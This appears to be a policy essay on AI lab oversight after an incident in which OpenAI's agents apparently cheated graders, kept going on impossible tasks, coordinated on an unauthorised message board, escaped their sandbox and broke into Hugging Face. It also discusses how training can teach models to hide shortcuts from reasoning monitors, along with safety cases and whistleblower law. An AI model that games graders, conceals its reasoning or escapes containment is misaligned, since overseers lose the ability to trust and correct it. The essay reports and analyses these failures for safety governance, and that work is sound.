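The shared system failed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They repaired the system and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had internet access again the next day.

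Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff investigated further only after another alarm on 19 July, and on 20 July they realised that their own agents were probably the attackers.

The decision on 27 June is the most troubling part of this record. By then the monitoring had worked and the responders had correctly identified the source, but they lacked either the authority or the inclination to stop a test over its subjects' misbehavior. If they had halted the test until they understood the message board, they might well have prevented the break-in two weeks later.

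### What OpenAI concluded and changed

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: they cheated to score well, kept going when a task appeared impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found them, and continued their attack for days without improving their scores.

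OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. In the runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have accessed, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI learned this by searching old records with software that reads a model's written reasoning. The evidence existed before the break-in, but nobody had looked for it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the estimate is somewhat flattering because OpenAI improved the monitoring software using lessons from this incident. The software will therefore be better at recognising a repeat than something new. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and the alert on 27 June did not lead to one.

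Some of OpenAI's changes directly addressed the causes. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and testing in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It isolated risky work more thoroughly from the internet and other systems. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

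OpenAI said less about the human decisions. The technical report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. It promised clearer rules on when to raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when a run continued until somebody saw enough reason to stop it.

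OpenAI's review changed decisions, but it came after the harm and under pressure to explain it. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI earlier in August to ask for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena two days before publication.

### The August pause

On 18 August, eight days before it published the review, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to test the research systems by attacking them and to strengthen their security, and some moved from other work to safety.

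In July, OpenAI stopped using a model after the model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, the company went further and paused training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety.

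The Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold, and Astra appeared to be reaching it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident in particular. If so, this is good evidence that companies should write down in advance what will make them stop. OpenAI kept the commitment when it became expensive, and did so before Astra itself had harmed anyone. But the break-in had made continuing much harder to defend, so it is impossible to know what OpenAI would have done if the break-in hadn't happened.

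OpenAI itself also judged whether Astra met the threshold, and it can change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. An update was probably overdue, but the new version will show whether the company keeps a commitment that has delayed it by two weeks.

Four days earlier, Anthropic had published its risk report, in which it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The two companies' self-reviews led to opposite decisions in the same week. Both could have been right, since their models and safeguards differ. But Anthropic had only just learned of break-ins by its own models, so it should probably have been less confident in its safeguards.

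### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It doubts that it can yet make these documents as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge unexpectedly.

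The Chinese financial press gave a detailed account of the guidelines. As 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains, the safety case has to cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and software check the training tasks and the graders for flaws that would reward cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- **Containment.** Engineers build several layers of isolation and keep trying to break them. They store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
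- **Monitoring.** Software has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and urgent alerts have deadlines. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Once the case is written, another staff member looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent. Unlike a premortem, this makes one person responsible for objecting. The team that wants to train the model must respond to the dissent.

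Senior leaders then review the safety case, and each can veto the run. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executive responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

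On paper, this is the best of the company's self-review practices. It comes before the run, puts the burden on those who want to proceed, and gives several people a veto. Its weakness is that the dissenter has no veto, and everyone who does is an executive of a company that profits from the model. A research chief who vetoes a run delays work they are responsible for. OpenAI could make the process easier to trust by publishing how many runs its leaders have vetoed or changed. A count of zero after a year would be a reason to ask whether the process has any effect, though it wouldn't prove that it has none.

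OpenAI published the guidelines during its second pause, which followed the 20 September incident and lasted until 1 October. The incident was a near miss, since the model only sent a question to an outside chatbot. Stopping so much work for 11 days was more cautious than the response in July, when tests resumed two days after responders found a serious compromise.

The September incident also tested the new rules. Software and staff noticed the behaviour quickly, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. The 30-minute rule was by then more than three weeks old. If the alert counted as severe, as an unexpected internet connection surely should, staff were about two hours late. The automatic pause in the September guidelines might not have helped, because it applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and somebody had acknowledged this one.

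By November OpenAI had closed that gap. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's current arrangements. 日本時事新聞 reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* page.

| Date | What could stop a run | How it relates to an actual incident |
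|---|---|---|
| 27 June | The judgement of staff on call | They advised against stopping |
| 26 August | Staff should pause after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false | On 20 September, stopping took two and a half hours |
| 28 September | An automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert, and a veto for each senior reviewer | A person had acknowledged the alert on 20 September |
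| 18 November | An automatic stop if a model reaches the internet, and a central halt within 35 seconds of an order | Would have applied on 20 September |

OpenAI has improved its rules each time they failed, which is how aviation became safe, but this means that each rule addresses the previous accident. An automatic stop is easy to define for internet access, because a model in an offline run either has a connection or doesn't. It is much harder to define for a model that is gradually learning to deceive, so people will still have to decide whether to stop the run, and their decision will depend on the quality of their evidence.

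### A worked safety case: hidden shortcuts

A company may want to show that a training run will not teach a model to hide its shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as looking up the answer. Models often mention shortcuts in the reasoning they write before they answer, where monitoring software can find them. If training penalizes the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

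Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a mistake in one training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A manager who saw only the 61% would have thought the training was a success. What monitoring software can find in the reasoning is

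visible shortcuts = all shortcuts × (1 − hidden share)

If the model took 1,000 shortcuts both before and after the mistake, Google's shares imply that the number visible in its reasoning would fall from 888 to 636. That would look like a 28% improvement, even though the model cheated just as often. The rest of the 61% could reflect a real fall in cheating or a difference in how Google counted. Either way, software that reads only the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts before the mistake and 64% after it.

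A safety case for the next run might divide the claim into three parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Objection that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No reward or penalty depends on the written reasoning | A check of the code, and records of exactly what each grader receives | A bug passes the reasoning to a grader anyway |
| The model mentions its shortcuts as often at the end of training as at the start | Tasks with planted shortcuts that leave a trace in the result, given to copies of the model saved during training | The model recognises the planted tasks and is honest only there |
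| Rewards for answers and actions do not teach concealment indirectly | A comparison with a smaller run that uses different graders | The effect appears only in larger models or longer runs |

Google's accident and Anthropic's similar error, described earlier, show that the first objection is realistic. A company's policy of never penalising reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't done so. The company needs to inspect what the graders received during the run, preferably with software that stops training if any reasoning reaches them.

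Checking whether a model's reasoning leaves things out requires evidence from outside that reasoning. Engineers can get this evidence by planting shortcuts. For example, they can put the answer to a task in a file that the model shouldn't open, use the file's records to see whether the model opened it, and then check whether the model said so.

If the hidden share starts at 11.2%, the company's engineers would need about 45 shortcuts at each stage of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as Google's, and more than 1,200 to detect a rise to 15%. A small test that finds no change therefore rules out a sharp rise but not a gradual one, and the company should state in its safety case which of the two its test covers.

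The third part is the hardest to support. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. This is a sensible response to the Hugging Face incident, but a model that loses reward for visible misconduct may become less likely to disclose misconduct in general. Pachocki has also said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, so even a perfect result on mentioning shortcuts wouldn't rule out others that the model considered but didn't mention.

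Companies have a strong reason not to penalize models in training for what they write in their reasoning, because other reviews depend on that reasoning. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader but wrote about it quite openly in their reasoning. Investigators could therefore reconstruct much of what happened and why. If earlier training had punished the reasoning, they would have had much less evidence to work with.

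Google says the accident illustrates why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy is good, but the accident happened because it failed in practice. A safety case would add a limit set before the run, such as stopping training if the hidden share rises by five percentage points, and name someone who can enforce it. Halfway through a run, that person could go back to a copy of the model saved before the problem began. If the problem were found only at the end, the company would have to either use a model that conceals its shortcuts or discard one it had already paid to train.

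## Whether staff can object and be heard

Even an excellent review can miss a danger if the one engineer who knows about it keeps quiet. Raising a problem can delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and managers may remember who caused the delay. Employees who fear losing their jobs or shares have good reason to hope that someone else will speak first.

Fear can make silence likely quite quickly. Suppose five people notice the same flaw, and each would report it with probability q. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

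(1 − q)⁵

With q at 40%, the chance that nobody speaks up is about 8%. If a colleague's dismissal frightens everyone and q falls to 10%, that chance rises to 59%. Real colleagues share the same fears, and each may assume that another has spoken, so silence is probably even more likely than this. Staff act on what they believe about a dismissal, so a company could weaken its own reviews by dismissing someone for a legitimate reason that it fails to explain.

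### Assigned and sincere dissent

One way to reduce the fear is to make objecting part of somebody's job, as OpenAI did when it required a staff member to write a dissent to each safety case. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues tested how well an assigned critic works. They had small groups discuss a problem on which one member disagreed with the rest. Some dissenters believed what they said. Others were playing devil's advocate, and the group either knew that they privately agreed with the position they were arguing, knew that they disagreed with it, or didn't know what they believed.

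Sincere dissenters led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate did, even the kind who agreed with the assigned position. In another experiment by Nemeth's team that year, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to come up with more arguments for what they already thought, which may explain the difference.

The participants had no careers at stake, and the researchers counted their ideas rather than testing whether they could avoid a disaster. Nemeth also held assigned critics to a high standard by comparing them with sincere ones. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. OpenAI's assigned dissenter is therefore probably better than no dissenter, but someone who already doubts that the run is safe would be better still,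 and to choose that person the company has to know who has doubts.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

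In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In a passage that the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 quotes, they wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They asked companies for four commitments:

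- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, while protecting trade secrets;
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed.

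The signatories had a recent example of what could happen to people who shared information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers that April, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety document he had shown to three outside researchers for comment.

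### A petition and two resignations

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A company can't easily punish that many people. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have since made their own proposals for pacing development. The summer's incidents may have influenced them more than the letter did, but the letter and these proposals are still the best recent sign that staff can object and be heard.

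When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). It reflects well on Anthropic that a safety lead could write this and keep his job, although a junior employee might not feel as secure. LaCasse relays a report that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for the bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

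David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI proceeds by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are getting bigger as its systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

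Robinson is right that OpenAI's rules for stopping a training run improved mainly after failures, and readers can check this for themselves. His claim about the culture is harder to check because it concerns what colleagues said and did in private.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

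The three replied on 8 October in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). In the letter and in posts online, each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job.
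- **Balesni** says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies this. The letter adds that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.
- **Wang** says that the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

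Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information or the rules involved, and METR declined to comment. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations.

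Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Someone could then break a rule while doing work that senior managers had encouraged. If that happened, it would matter whether OpenAI had dismissed less outspoken people for similar breaches. The company could let an independent lawyer examine the evidence, compare the case with earlier ones and publish a conclusion without the confidential material.

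The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November, so that work continued. But those assessors are restricted in whom they may speak to, which suggests that the fear about access was reasonable.

### Whom the law protects

SB 53 added a section on whistleblowers (reproduced by FindLaw) to California's Labor Code. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few specialists, and a court may have to decide which. Other employees are protected when they report a breach of the law, which now includes a company's failure to follow its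 own safety framework. Contractors have neither protection because legislators removed them from the bill.

In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A worker may go to the employer or straight to the authorities. Going public is mainly a last resort, when the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent. The directive also covers contractors and job applicants, but only for reports about breaches of law. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly fills this gap. It says one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

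The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protection for private-sector workers generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and that warnings about AI safety are mostly not covered. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

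| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | Only catastrophic ones |
| California, general law | All employees | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Not covered |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Supervisors and public bodies | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
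| EU directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Mostly not covered |
| US federal law | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Generally not covered for private-sector staff |

SB 53 applies the same high threshold for a catastrophe to whistleblowers as it does elsewhere in the law. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough to qualify a whistleblower for protection. If an engineer had gone to the California attorney general in June about the agents' message board, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophe above that threshold was foreseeable. The break-in that followed was below the threshold for a reportable incident, so the engineer could not have counted on protection.

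SB 53 doesn't protect someone who takes concerns to a journalist or an independent evaluator such as METR. Staff who work with evaluators therefore depend on the company's permission, and the whistleblower section may not help them if the company later decides they went too far.

The law is fairly generous to employees who do qualify. Once they show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. When deciding on a temporary order, a judge must also consider the chilling effect on colleagues. The maximum fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so a lawsuit for damages is a bigger deterrent.

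Lawsuits may also be the only way to find out why a company dismissed someone, because the timing can make retaliation look plausible but proving it takes internal records. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In June a former engineer at xAI sued the company, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

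### The companies' own channels

Large frontier developers in California must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

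Some companies had made promises before the law required them to. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, and promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

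These promises meet much of what the 2024 letter asked for, but anonymity is difficult in a small team. If only three people have seen a test result, a manager can guess who reported it. A published policy also doesn't show whether staff trust it. A company would reveal more by publishing how many reports it received each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who reported openly still worked there a year later.

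### Secrets worth keeping

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what staff share, since technical details could help attackers or speed up rivals. The dismissed researchers seem to agree. They deny telling The Information about an OpenAI technique said to make models harder to monitor, and they say the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such models.

This is a good argument for controlling where a warning goes, but a weak one for punishing every disclosure. An official with secure facilities can read a sensitive document without giving it to a rival. The same reasoning supports the EU's order of recipients, which reserves publication for cases where the authorities have failed or there is no time. That order works only if the authorities can respond. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks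 no law, so an employee there might follow the rules exactly and see nothing happen.

Clear rules would also help the company. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If it did, staff would know in advance which documents they could share, and OpenAI could more easily show that a dismissal was fair.

### What a resignation can show

A resignation is good evidence that one well-informed person thought the problem serious enough to give up a job. It is weaker evidence about the whole company, because unhappy people are more likely to leave and to explain why in public. The absence of public resignations is even harder to interpret. While OpenAI's old exit terms were in force, a former employee might have stayed silent because they were satisfied or because they wanted to keep $2 million.

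Complaints are stronger evidence when people in different teams make similar ones. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* mentions that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had hinted at restrictions on research when he left in October 2024. OpenAI denies suppressing research and says it has expanded its economic work. These complaints are about publication, while Robinson's was about the pace of launches, so they may reflect separate problems. Former employees also read one another's statements, so they may come to describe their experiences in similar terms.

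Records of what happened to particular warnings would be better evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of OpenAI's internal culture. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask for messages from before the attack, which might show who warned whom and what managers replied.
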